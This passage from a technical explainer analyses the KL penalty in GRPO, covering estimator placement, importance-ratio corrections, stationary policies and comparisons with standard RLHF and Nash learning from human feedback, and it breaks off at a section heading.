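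A penalty with the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) therefore only weakly discourages the policy from adopting an answer that π_ref rarely gives, but strongly discourages it from abandoning one that π_ref often gives, even if that answer is wrong. KL(π‖π_ref) does the reverse. Yao and colleagues call KL(π_ref‖π) "mode-covering" and KL(π‖π_ref) "mode-seeking".

In practice, the KL penalty protects the reference policy's usual answers erratically. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer 20% of the time and the trained policy gives it 0.1% of the time. The answer's multiplier is −199, but the answer appears in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight. The push is right on average, but it comes as a rare, very large update, and an answer that stops appearing in the samples gets no protection.

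### The importance-ratio repair

Vojnovic and Yun propose a repair that fits on one line. They multiply the penalty by the importance ratio ρ = π/π_old, which GRPO already applies to the advantage:

D = ρ (u − log u − 1)

The ratio corrects for sampling from the old policy, so the expected penalty is now KL(π‖π_ref) as a function of the parameters, and its gradient is correct. This can also be checked sample by sample. Since ∇ρ = ρ ∇log π, differentiating the product restores the missing term, the u's cancel, and the multiplier becomes −ρ log u.

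At the first update after sampling, ρ equals 1, so the repair leaves the penalty's value unchanged, but it changes the gradient because ρ depends on the parameters. Code that treats ρ as a constant therefore gets no benefit at that update. The mismatch is present even with one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*'s run, so stale samples are not its cause.

With the repaired penalty, GRPO's stationary policies combine the expected standardised advantage with the reference policy by logarithmic pooling, as standard RLHF does with the reward. Vojnovic and Yun note that also dropping the division by the standard deviation gives essentially the same result as RLHF.

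Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same omission at the token level in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. Their method, RPG, beats DAPO, a popular GRPO variant, by up to 6 percentage points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. RPG also changes the clipping and updates the reference policy during training, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the KL term.

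### Penalties in the loss and in the reward

Standard RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, as Lambert points out. A penalty in the reward acts as a fixed score, so the gradient is D ∇log π. A penalty in the loss gives ∇D. Several estimators of the same divergence are in use, and combining them with the two placements gives quite different penalties. For whole answers sampled from the current policy, with no standardisation of the penalised reward, they work out as follows:

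| Penalty | Placement | Multiplier on ∇log π | Divergence whose gradient it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log u | Reward | −log u | KL(π‖π_ref) |
| −log u | Loss | 1 | None (averages to zero) |
| ½(log u)² | Loss | −log u | KL(π‖π_ref) |
| u − log u − 1 | Loss (GRPO) | 1 − u | KL(π_ref‖π) |
| ρ(u − log u − 1) | Loss | −log u | KL(π‖π_ref) |
| u − log u − 1 | Reward | u − log u − 1 | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) |

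The k1, k2 and k3 estimators are −log u, ½(log u)² and u − log u − 1. The k2 estimator gives a biased estimate of the divergence's value but the correct gradient when used in the loss. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites two papers that recommend it for this reason.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, placing k1 and k3 in either the reward or the loss. They used five answers per prompt and the leave-one-out advantage, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, which is GRPO's version. k1 in the loss should have no effect on average, but it made training unstable for Qwen at β = 0.1 and 1, and for Llama at every β they tried except 0.1. A likely reason is noise, since the term pushes down every sampled answer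 equally and cancels only on average.

The last row of the table may explain why training collapsed with k3 in the reward. In the earlier two-answer example, where the probability of the right answer rises from 25% to 99%, the quantity that the penalty pushes down is already 1.32 − 2.89 = −1.57. It falls without limit as the probability of the wrong answer approaches zero. The penalty therefore pushes the policy further away from the reference policy when the two are already far apart.

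Shah and colleagues report that putting k1 in the reward, which gives an unbiased gradient, produced models that did better on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Their results support penalising KL(π‖π_ref) correctly, but also show that GRPO's mismatched gradient doesn't by itself destabilise training.

### Token by token

A penalty computed on whole answers would be unusable for long ones. If every token in a 1,000-token answer is 1% more likely under the reference policy, then u is 1.01 to the power 1,000, about 21,000. Implementations instead compute a ratio u_t for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it (the prefix). In this example, each token gets a multiplier of −0.01.

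The earlier derivation still holds at a single prefix, where the penalty's gradient, averaged over the next token, equals the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) between the two next-token distributions. But the prefixes come from answers sampled from the trained policy, whereas KL(π_ref‖π) over whole answers would average over prefixes sampled from the reference policy. If the policy stops opening answers in a certain way, the token-level penalty pushes against that change at the opening but does not act on the text that would have followed.

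For single tokens, the direction of the divergence also matters less. A token that has become 10% more likely gets a multiplier of 0.091 from GRPO's penalty and 0.095 from KL(π‖π_ref). The difference is substantial only for tokens whose probability has changed severalfold. Whole-answer ratios multiply many small changes together, so a policy can be far from the reference policy over whole answers even when almost all its token ratios are close to 1.

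Yao and colleagues identify a different error, which doesn't shrink in this way. Choosing a token also determines which prefixes come later, and therefore how much KL divergence the rest of the answer adds. Suppose a policy can open an answer with A or B, and is as likely as the reference policy to choose either. After A, its log-ratio to the reference policy is 0.02 per token for 500 tokens, a total of 10. After B, the log-ratio is zero throughout. A policy trained to maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence should become less likely to choose A. But the local penalty on the opening token is zero, because u_t = 1 there.

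For the objective with KL(π‖π_ref), Yao and colleagues derive the correct multiplier on the direction of token t:

A − β Σ_{j≥t} log( π(o_j | prefix) / π_ref(o_j | prefix) )

where A is the GRPO advantage. The sum runs over the token itself and all later ones. Earlier tokens drop out because the current choice can't affect them. The theorem covers a broad class of divergences, and in each case the local penalty omits the later terms.

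The proposed corrections differ in whether they account for a token's effect on later KL penalties. The ratio ρ for a whole answer depends on every token, so Vojnovic and Yun's repair includes those penalties. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) writes the GRPO objective as ρ(A − β log(π/π_ref)) for whole answers, which has the same effect on average. Token-level corrections such as Zhang and colleagues' weight and the k2 estimator fix the gradient at each prefix but ignore a token's effect on later prefixes. Hongyu Zang's proposal in an online note has the same limitation. It computes the KL term over the entire vocabulary instead of the sampled tokens.

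### Why not subtract the KL cost from the reward?

If each answer's reward included its total KL penalty, each token's advantage would reflect some of the penalty from later tokens. Standard RLHF includes the penalty in the reward, and Shah and colleagues found this stable. GRPO, however, divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so subtracting the penalty first changes the objective.

Let K be the KL divergence on a prompt. Yao and colleagues show that with large groups the expected update becomes

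(1/σ̃) ∇( p − βK )

where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the rewards after subtracting the KL cost. The intended objective is GRPO's transform of the success rate, the arcsine, minus βK. The reward part should have the factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) and the KL part should have none. Here both get the same factor, so the effective β varies from prompt to prompt. Even ignoring the effect of the KL cost on σ̃, the penalty counts 4.59 times on a prompt solved 5% of the time and twice on one solved half the time. The KL cost also enters σ̃, so it changes the weight on the reward too.

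Putting the KL penalty in the reward also causes a problem when every answer in a group is wrong, which is more likely in small groups. At a success rate of 5%, 77% of groups of five contain only wrong answers. Ordinary GRPO gives all the answers in such a group an advantage of zero. With the KL penalty in the reward, their rewards differ, and standardising magnifies the differences. For example, five wrong answers with KL penalties of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 get advantages of +1.41, +0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. These don't depend on β, because β scales both the differences in reward and the standard deviation. Lowering β therefore doesn't shrink the advantages until the differences are as small as the constant that implementations add to the standard deviation.

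Yao and colleagues therefore standardise the original rewards first and then subtract the future KL penalty, as in the formula above. Their method, FRPO, adds about ten lines of code to a standard GRPO trainer and needs no extra passes through the model.

### How the placements compare in training

Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems with groups of five answers and β = 0.01 for FRPO. Putting the KL cost in the reward before standardising made training collapse for all three. The other methods gave these pass@16 scores, in per cent:

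| Model | Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | GRPO, no KL | 78.6 | 25.8 | 16.8 | 57.2 |
| | GRPO, KL in loss | 77.1 | 27.2 | 18.3 | 54.9 |
| | FRPO | 85.3 | 27.0 | 20.3 | 59.1 |
| 4B | GRPO, no KL | 86.2 | 29.4 | 34.2 | 64.3 |
| | GRPO, KL in loss | 91.1 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 72.5 |
| | FRPO | 92.9 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 72.2 |
| 30B | GRPO, no KL | 91.6 | 53.1 | 27.5 | 66.3 |
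| | GRPO, KL in loss | 90.2 | 51.3 | 22.0 | 62.9 |
| | FRPO | 96.1 | 63.9 | 45.2 | 77.7 |

FRPO had the best score on all six benchmarks for the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It did much less well on the 4B model, where the ordinary loss penalty beat it on both AIME sets and had higher average accuracy per answer on all six benchmarks. Compared with no penalty, the ordinary penalty helped the 4B model on every benchmark and hurt the 30B model on every benchmark. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the reported standard deviations on those sets range from about 2 to 4.5 points.

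The comparison also confounds the form of the penalty with its strength. For a token followed by 2,000 others with an average log-ratio of 0.02, FRPO at β = 0.01 subtracts 0.4 from the advantage. A local penalty with the same β contributes about 0.0002. The paper's table of settings gives no β for the baselines, and a much larger β might have helped the local penalty too. FRPO's gain on the 30B model could therefore come from including later tokens in the penalty or from a stronger pull towards the reference policy.

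In a separate test on the 1.7B model, Yao and colleagues found that KL(π‖π_ref) worked better than KL(π_ref‖π). They suggest that KL(π_ref‖π) keeps the model's answers more varied than is useful for mathematics.

### How often is the penalty on?

Two widely used open-source training libraries differ on whether the penalty belongs in GRPO. In early 2025, Vojnovic and Yun cited a default of β = 0.04 in TRL, Hugging Face's library. The default is now 0. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page, recent studies found the penalty inessential, and leaving it out has become common practice. At β = 0, TRL doesn't load the reference model, which saves memory and time. TRL also has an optional bias correction for the KL term, which is off by default.

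The other library, verl, has the penalty off in its general configuration, but its *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page tells users to switch it on for GRPO. verl's *Config Explanation*, last updated in October 2026, sets the weight to 0.001 and uses the k3 estimator in the loss. Changing the estimator to "k3+" keeps k3's value but takes the gradient from k2, which changes the next-token divergence that the training run penalises.

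Some published recipes and defaults still include the penalty. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses β = 0.001 in an example recipe for reproducing *DeepSeek-R1*. EasyDeL, a smaller library, still had the old default of 0.04 in mid-2026. The β values from different methods are not directly comparable, because the same β is a far stronger penalty when it multiplies a sum over all later tokens, as in FRPO, than when it multiplies a single token's term.

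## Which policies does GRPO leave unchanged when the penalty is on?

With the penalty on, GRPO leaves a policy unchanged if each answer's probability equals its reference probability divided by 1 − P/β, where P is the answer's average advantage. Vojnovic and Yun derived this condition in February 2025. At the values of β in common use, a policy that meets the condition gives almost all the probability to the better answer, even if the reference policy rarely gives that answer. Training does not always reach such a policy.

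### The objective on one prompt

Vojnovic and Yun drop the clip and let the policy be any distribution over answers, chosen separately for each prompt. A real model can't choose these distributions independently, because all its prompts share one set of parameters. Vojnovic and Yun also require that the policy never give an answer to which the reference policy assigns probability zero, since the penalty would then be infinite. Language models meet this condition because their output layer gives every token positive probability.

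They then define the group-relative preference of an answer o, written P_G(o|π_old). Put o in a group, sample the other G − 1 answers from the old policy, and compute o's standardised advantage. The preference is the average of that advantage over all such groups, and also over the rewards if the grader is random. The importance ratio converts averages under π_old into averages under π, so the objective of one step on one prompt becomes

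J(π) = Σ_o π(o) P_G(o|π_old) − β Σ_o π_old(o) (u − log u − 1), where u = π_ref(o)/π(o)

A stationary policy maximises J when π_old is set to that same policy. In game theory terms, it is a best reply to itself, because each new answer is compared with answers from π_old.

### Deriving the fixed-point equation

Differentiating J with respect to the probability of one answer gives

∂J/∂π(o) = P_G(o|π_old) − β · (π_old(o)/π(o)) · (1 − u)

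The probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At a maximum, the derivative must be the same number, λ, for every answer with positive probability. Otherwise, moving probability from an answer with a smaller derivative to one with a larger derivative would increase J.

Now set π_old equal to π and write P(o) for P_G(o|π). The ratio π_old/π becomes 1, which leaves

P(o) − β (1 − π_ref(o)/π(o)) = λ

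Solving for the reference probability gives

π_ref(o) = π(o) · (1 − (P(o) − λ)/β)

To find λ, sum both sides over all answers. The left side is 1. The right side is 1 − (P̄ − λ)/β, where P̄ is the average preference under π. So λ = P̄, and the fixed-point equation is

π_ref(o) = π(o) · (1 − (P(o) − P̄)/β)

The difference P(o) − P̄ is the excess preference of the answer. The advantages in any group sum to zero, so when the whole group comes from one policy, P̄ is zero and an answer's excess preference equals its expected advantage.

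Under a stationary policy with β = 0.04, an answer with an expected advantage of 0.02 has twice its reference probability. The factor is 4 for an advantage of 0.03 and 10 for 0.036. An answer with an expected advantage of −1 keeps 1/26 of its reference probability. Bad answers become rare but never disappear, as expected from a penalty with the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π).

The equation also requires every answer's excess preference to be smaller than β, because reference probabilities are positive and so the bracket must be positive too. At β = 0.04, no answer can have an average advantage of 0.04 or more under a stationary policy, whereas a correct answer in a group of eight with one other correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73. With pass-or-fail rewards, a policy can meet this condition only if nearly every group contains only correct answers, which makes nearly every advantage zero.

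### Pairs and large groups

For G = 2, each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is also half that gap. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation therefore gives +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one, whether the rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. A tie gives both zero. An answer's preference is thus its probability of beating another sampled answer minus its probability of losing to it.

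Vojnovic and Yun point out that, apart from constants, this is the reward term in Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on pairwise comparisons instead of scores.

Keeping only the order can change which answer wins. Suppose answer A always scores 0.5, while answer B scores 1 with probability 40% and 0.4 with probability 60%. B has the higher average, 0.64, but A beats it 60% of the time. GRPO with pairs therefore favours A. With large groups it favours B, because the preference then converges to

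P(o) = (r(o) − r̄)/σ(π)

where r(o) is the answer's expected reward, r̄ the policy's average reward and σ(π) the standard deviation of rewards under the policy. Substituting this into the fixed-point equation gives

π_ref(o) = π(o) · (1 − (r(o) − r̄)/(βσ(π)))

Here β appears only in the product βσ(π), which Vojnovic and Yun interpret as the effective weight of the penalty. As a policy concentrates on answers with equal rewards, σ shrinks and the pull towards the reference policy weakens. With pass-or-fail rewards, the effective weight is β/2 at a success rate of 50% and about β/10 at 99%. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

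### Closed forms for two answers

When a prompt has only two possible answers, a and b, one can solve the equation exactly. Let x be the stationary probability of the better answer a, and r its reference probability. For pairs, define the confidence margin γ as the probability that a beats b minus the probability that b beats a. Answer a meets b in a share 1 − x of its pairs, so its preference is γ(1 − x), and the fixed-point equation becomes

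β(x − r) = γ x(1 − x)

This is a quadratic with one non-negative solution:

x = ½ · ( 1 − β/γ + √( (1 − β/γ)² + 4(β/γ) r ) )

x depends on β and γ only through the ratio β/γ. As this ratio goes to zero, x goes to 1, and as it grows, x falls toward r. When β equals γ, x is √r.

For large groups, σ is √(x(1 − x)) times the gap between the two rewards. The gap cancels, which leaves

β(x − r) = √(x(1 − x))

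Squaring gives another quadratic. Its larger root is the solution, since squaring also introduces a false one below r:

x = ( 2β²r + 1 + √(1 + 4β² r(1 − r)) ) / ( 2(1 + β²) )

These formulas give the lower bounds x ≥ 1 − β/γ for pairs and x ≥ 1/(1 + β²) for large groups. Both bounds also follow from the rule that no excess preference reaches β. For pairs, γ(1 − x) < β rearranges to x > 1 − β/γ. Neither bound depends on the reference probability.

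This example uses β = 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, a reference policy that gives the right answer 20% of the time, and a grader that makes no mistakes (γ = 1). For pairs, the term under the square root is 0.96² + 4 · 0.04 · 0.2 = 0.9536, so x = (0.96 + √0.9536)/2 = 0.968. For large groups, the formula gives 0.999. The lower bounds are 0.960 for pairs and 0.998 for large groups. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that at such values of β the result may mostly reflect the reward.

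The same algebra covers pass-or-fail prompts with any number of possible answers, because all correct answers have the same preference. It also extends to group sizes in between. If w_G(p) is the finite-group weight on ∇p derived earlier, a correct answer's preference is (1 − p) w_G(p), and the stationary success probability solves

β(p − p_ref) = p(1 − p) w_G(p)

With p_ref = 20%, the solutions are:

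| β | Pairs | G = 8 | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.92% | 99.97% | 99.9999% |
| 0.04 | 96.8% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 44.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 28.0% | 29.1% |

Larger groups give the reward more weight relative to the penalty, because their advantages are larger when successes or failures are rare. A penalty on whole answers, rather than on single tokens, has a substantial effect only when β is around 1 or more.

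Unlike the formula for pairs, the large-group formula assumes that the same answer always earns the same reward, because it includes only the variance between the two answers. Suppose a noisy grader passes answer a 60% of the time and answer b 40% of the time. Then a beats b with probability 0.36 and loses with probability 0.16, so γ = 0.2. At β = 0.04 and r = 20%, the stationary probability of a for pairs is 84.7%. The large-group formula still gives 99.9%, since it depends only on which expected reward is higher. Including the grader's noise in the standard deviation that GRPO divides by lowers the large-group result to about 92%. So even with large groups, an unreliable grader leaves the reference policy more influence than the closed form implies.

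### The jump at zero

If the reference policy never gives answer a, then x = 0 by the support assumption. If it gives a with any positive probability, x is at least 1 − β/γ for pairs. At β = 0.04 and γ = 1, the stationary probability x therefore jumps from 0 to at least 96% once the reference probability is above zero. For pairs, this jump exists only when β < γ. For large groups, it exists at every β and has size 1/(1 + β²).

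This follows from comparing how strongly the reward and the penalty push on x, the probability of a, when r is tiny. For pairs, the reward pushes x up with strength γ, and the penalty pushes it down with strength β(x − r)/(x(1 − x)). While x is small, the penalty's strength is at most about β, no matter how many times more likely a has become. If β is below γ, x therefore rises until it is close to 1 − β/γ. For large groups, the reward's strength is 1/√(x(1 − x)), which grows without limit as x approaches zero, so it overcomes the penalty for any β.

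The closed forms are continuous, and at r = 0 they give 1 − β/γ (for β below γ) and 1/(1 + β²). The value of zero comes from the support assumption, which Vojnovic and Yun need because the penalty's value is infinite at r = 0, although its gradient is finite there. A language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit matters, and a tiny reference probability barely lowers the resting point.

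The reference policy's chance of giving the right answer does greatly affect how long training takes to reach the resting probability. If that chance is one in a million, only about one group of eight in 125,000 will contain the right answer at the start. The resting probability is 96% or more according to the equation, but a training run of ordinary length would most likely never sample the answer at all.

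### Does training reach the stationary policies?

The optimality conditions find points where the slope of J is zero, and such a point need not be a maximum. For example, with pairs, β = γ = 1 and a reference probability of 1%, the closed form gives x = √0.01 = 10%. But if π_old gives a with probability 10%, J has a local minimum at x = 10%, because the penalty on an answer stops being convex once the answer is more than twice as likely as under the reference policy. A trainer that fully maximised J at each step would move away from this point. With two answers, the problem arises only when x is below one third. For pairs, this requires β to exceed two thirds of γ, so the usual small values of β avoid it.

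Training with small steps works better because it recomputes J before the policy has moved far. For two answers, the expected update is ∇x multiplied by the upward force minus the downward force. This difference is positive below the resting point and negative above it, so small steps move the policy towards that point from either side, including in the 10% example. This argument treats each prompt separately and ignores sampling noise. When prompts share parameters, an update that improves the policy on one prompt can push it away from the resting point for another.

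Stale samples can also prevent training from settling. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) simulated a softmax policy over eight answers with fixed rewards, in the limit of infinite groups. They penalised KL(π‖π_ref) with β = 1, so their resting point differs from Vojnovic and Yun's. With fresh samples, the average reward rose smoothly to its resting value. As the sampling policy lagged further behind the policy being trained, the reward overshot and oscillated around that value, and with enough lag the oscillation never died out.

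Their linear approximation predicts that the steady approach fails when

K · η · (lag in steps) > 1 − μ

where η is the learning rate, μ the momentum and K the strength of the pull towards the resting point, which they measured separately. In the main simulation, η = 0.3, μ = 0.8 and K = 0.12, which gives a threshold of about 5.6 steps. The simulations matched the predicted boundary best at small learning rates. The approximation also predicts that the oscillations grow without bound, but in the simulation they stayed bounded because probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1.

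When the penalty is KL(π‖π_ref) and each step fully maximises the objective, GRPO can also have several fixed points. Mroueh proves convergence only for starting policies near a fixed point and for β above a bound.

Leaving out clipping has little effect on where the resting points are. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that for small enough steps the clipped update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when the unclipped one does. At a resting point every importance ratio is 1, so the clip never takes effect. In their exact simulations, clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early in training, yet every run converged to the unclipped resting point. Reusing each sampled batch for several updates did shift the result. With eight passes, the probabilities differed from the predicted ones by up to 0.074 in total, with more weight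 on the top answers.

Gao and colleagues also tested predicted resting points on a real language model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer four-option prompts with a single letter, so they could read the policy directly from the model's output probabilities. The options had fixed rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group. Like a KL penalty, this bonus can leave several answers with nonzero probability at the resting point. In all 12 runs for which they had a formula, the four final probabilities differed from the prediction by a total of at most 0.018. GRPO with division by the standard deviation has no such formula, but its policies came within 0.01 per option of a numerical prediction at group sizes of 4 and 8. None of these runs used a KL penalty, so they support the general approach of predicting training outcomes from resting points but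 do not test Vojnovic and Yun's equation.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a GRPO run that did not appear to settle. GRPO's gradient stayed large even after its error had levelled off at 12.7%, and its policy kept changing. The paper compares GRPO with a method that trains the policy to match a target distribution, and whose gradient vanishes once the policy matches it. That method's gradient fell almost to zero after about 300 episodes.

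A policy can be at a resting point even if its batch gradients stay nonzero, because only the average update has to be zero and each batch is a random sample. At the 96.8% resting point for pairs, about 6% of pairs still contain one right and one wrong answer, and each of those produces advantages of +1 and −1. The resulting updates cancel against the penalty only on average, so the policy still moves a little at every step. Telling these fluctuations apart from real drift requires averaging the gradient over many batches, which a plot of gradient size during training doesn't do.

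## How does GRPO weigh reward against the reference policy, compared with standard RLHF?

Standard RLHF and GRPO both multiply each answer's reference probability by a factor that rises with its reward. In standard RLHF, the factor is an exponential of the reward. In GRPO, it is 1/(1 − x), where x is the answer's excess preference divided by β, so it also depends on the current policy. On pass-or-fail prompts, both methods give nearly all the probability to correct answers at commonly used values of β. With graded rewards, they can favour different answers.

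### The optimum of standard RLHF

On one prompt, standard RLHF maximises the expected reward minus the penalty:

Σ_o π(o) r(o) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each answer's probability must equal the same number λ:

r(o) − β( log(π(o)/π_ref(o)) + 1 ) = λ

The log-ratio is therefore r(o)/β plus a constant, and the optimal policy is

π*(o) = π_ref(o) · e^{r(o)/β} / Z, where Z = Σ_o π_ref(o) e^{r(o)/β}

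Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest exactly when π = π*. Standard RLHF therefore has exactly one optimum for each prompt, wherever training starts.

Vojnovic and Yun describe this optimum as logarithmic pooling, a method for merging several experts' probability distributions into one. One expert is the reference policy. The other is the distribution s(o), proportional to e^{r(o)}, that the rewards alone would suggest. Pooling adds their logarithms with weights 1 and 1/β:

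log π*(o) = log π_ref(o) + (1/β) log s(o) + constant

Suppose a prompt has one right answer (reward 1) and one wrong answer (reward 0), and the reference policy gives the right one 20% of the time. A softmax over the rewards alone gives the right answer a probability of 73.1%. Pooling the two distributions at β = 1 multiplies the reference odds of 0.25 by e, which gives odds of 0.68 and a probability of 40.5%. At β = 0.1 the result is 99.98%, higher than either distribution's probability, because the weights on the reference policy and the reward, 1 and 10, add up to more than 1. An ordinary average of the two probabilities would always lie between 20% and 73.1%. Pooling also gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under either distribution, so an answer the reference policy never produces stays at zero whatever its reward.

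### The exponential and 1/(1 − x)

GRPO's stationary-policy equation has the same shape, π(o) = π_ref(o) · 1/(1 − x(o)). The two factors compare as follows:

| x | e^x | 1/(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite |

GRPO's factor and standard RLHF's exponential are nearly equal near x = 0. For very bad answers, the exponential shrinks much faster. For good answers, GRPO's factor goes to infinity as x approaches 1, while the exponential reaches only 2.72.

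The value of x never reaches 1, where GRPO's formula would become infinite, because a good answer's advantage shrinks as the policy gives that answer more often. The formula also needs no normalising constant Z, because x averages zero under the policy, which makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Because GRPO's weighting of reward depends on the policy, one answer's reward can change how GRPO treats two others. Suppose a prompt has three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 10, all equally likely under the reference policy, and β is 0.04. Standard RLHF and GRPO both make the answers worth 0 and 1 rare. Standard RLHF makes the answer worth 1 about 72 billion times as likely as the one worth 0, whatever the third answer earns. GRPO with large groups makes it only about 1.1 times as likely, because both rewards are far below the average under a policy that nearly always gives the best answer.

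The scale of the rewards also matters in standard RLHF but not in GRPO. Multiplying every reward by 10 in standard RLHF has the same effect as dividing β by 10, and would raise the 40.5% above to 99.98%. In GRPO it has no effect, because the group's standard deviation grows by the same factor. A value of β tuned for one method is therefore of little help in choosing β for the other.

### KL direction or division by the standard deviation?

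GRPO departs from standard RLHF in the direction of the KL gradient and in dividing by the standard deviation. To separate the two, take a pass-or-fail prompt, large groups and a whole-answer penalty, and write p for the success probability. At a resting point, the reward pushes p up as hard as the penalty pushes it down. The upward push is 1 without division and 1/√(p(1 − p)) with it. The downward push is

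β ( log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) ) for KL(π‖π_ref)

β (p − p_ref)/(p(1 − p)) for KL(π_ref‖π)

With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.2, the four combinations come to rest at these success probabilities:

| Penalty gradient | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref), reverse KL | 0.405 (standard RLHF) | 0.681 |
| KL(π_ref‖π), forward KL | 0.447 | 0.670 (GRPO) |

The top-left value is the pooling result from above. The value below it solves p − 0.2 = p(1 − p), which reduces to p² = 0.2. GRPO's value comes from the closed form for large groups, (1.4 + √1.64)/4. The remaining value is the numerical solution of log(p/(1 − p)) + log 4 = 1/√(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.681, both sides are about 2.15.

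That last equation has another solution at p = 0.935. Mroueh's recursion settles at 0.681 when it starts from 0.2, but it climbs to 1 when it starts above 0.935, because the reward then outweighs the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun found the same pattern of two solutions for large β and none for small β. At p_ref = 0.2, the solutions disappear once β falls below about 0.9, and the success probability then climbs to 1.

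In this example, dividing the reward by its standard deviation adds 28 percentage points under KL(π‖π_ref) and 22 under KL(π_ref‖π), while changing the direction of the KL divergence moves the result by at most 4. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is never above ½, so dividing by it at least doubles the weight of the reward. On a single prompt, this acts like a smaller β, and standard RLHF would also reach 0.681 if β were 0.466 instead of 1. No single β can reproduce the effect across many prompts, because the standard deviation differs between prompts.

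The KL direction matters more when the reference policy rarely succeeds. If p_ref is one in a million and β is still 1, standard RLHF raises the success probability to 2.7 in a million. Changing only the KL direction gives 0.1%, adding only the division by the group's standard deviation gives 1.2%, and doing both gives 50%. These are the values where training settles with small steps and extremely large groups. With realistic group sizes, the division has much less effect on such rare successes.

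At β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, all four combinations favour the reward almost entirely. With p_ref = 0.2, the probability of a wrong answer under standard RLHF is about one in 18 billion, and adding division drives it to zero. With KL(π_ref‖π), the probability is 3.2% without division and 0.1% with it. The reference policy's small remaining influence therefore comes from the KL direction.

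### When the methods favour different answers

With pass-or-fail rewards, all four combinations move the policy towards correct answers and differ only in how far they move it. With graded rewards, they can favour different answers. Suppose answer a always earns 1, while answer b earns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Answer b has the higher average reward, 4, but a beats it 60% of the time.

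Standard RLHF, applied to the expected reward, favours answer b, as does GRPO with large groups. GRPO with pairs favours answer a because it counts only which answer scores higher. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and β is 0.04, GRPO's stationary policy gives answer a 91% of the time with pairs and 3% of the time with large groups. Standard RLHF practically never gives answer a.

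Between these extremes, the favoured answer can depend on the current policy. Leaving the penalty aside, if the policy gives a and b equally often, groups of up to four favour a and groups of five or more favour b. But if the policy almost always gives a, a typical group of eight has at most one b. A lone b gets an advantage of +2.65 if it earns 10 and −2.65 if it earns 0, however large the gap in reward. Since b earns 0 more often than 10, GRPO makes it less likely. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, GRPO favours b if the policy already gives it more than about 17% of the time, and a otherwise. At this common group size, two training runs with the same rewards can end up with opposite answers because they started from different policies.

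The better choice depends on what the reward measures. If it measures something that adds up, such as money earned, b is better. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, the 10 shows only that b won, and a is better.

### Pairs and Nash learning from human feedback

GRPO with pairs is similar to a method designed for rewards of the second kind. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates P(o ≻ o'), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer o to answer o'. The goal is a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the payoff is the probability of winning.

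With a KL penalty for each player, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

π(o) ∝ π_ref(o) · exp( (1/β) E_{o'~π}[ P(o ≻ o') ] )

This is logarithmic pooling again, with the probability of beating the policy's own answers in place of a fixed reward.

For pairs without ties, GRPO's preference for an answer is 2P − 1, so the reward terms agree up to a constant and a factor of 2. With Vojnovic and Yun's correction to the penalty, GRPO's stationary policy is exactly the Nash equilibrium for a penalty weight of β/2. Without the correction, 1/(1 − x) replaces the exponential. In the example with answers a and b, the corrected version chooses a 99.3% of the time, and ordinary GRPO chooses it 91% of the time.

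GRPO also differs from standard RLHF in comparing each answer with others from the old policy, which is a form of self-play. Self-play can circle around an equilibrium without settling, so Munos and colleagues draw the opponent's answers from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, and prove that the policy itself converges. They tested this on summarising Reddit posts, with a large language model as judge. Self-play won 48.9% of its comparisons against an RLHF baseline, while a mixture with weight 0.125 on the reference policy won 59.8%. They caution that the RLHF comparison isn't like for like, because the methods rely on different learned models. Still, the result suggests that the choice of opponent matters, and GRPO has no counterpart to the mixture.

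### When rewards stand for people's preferences

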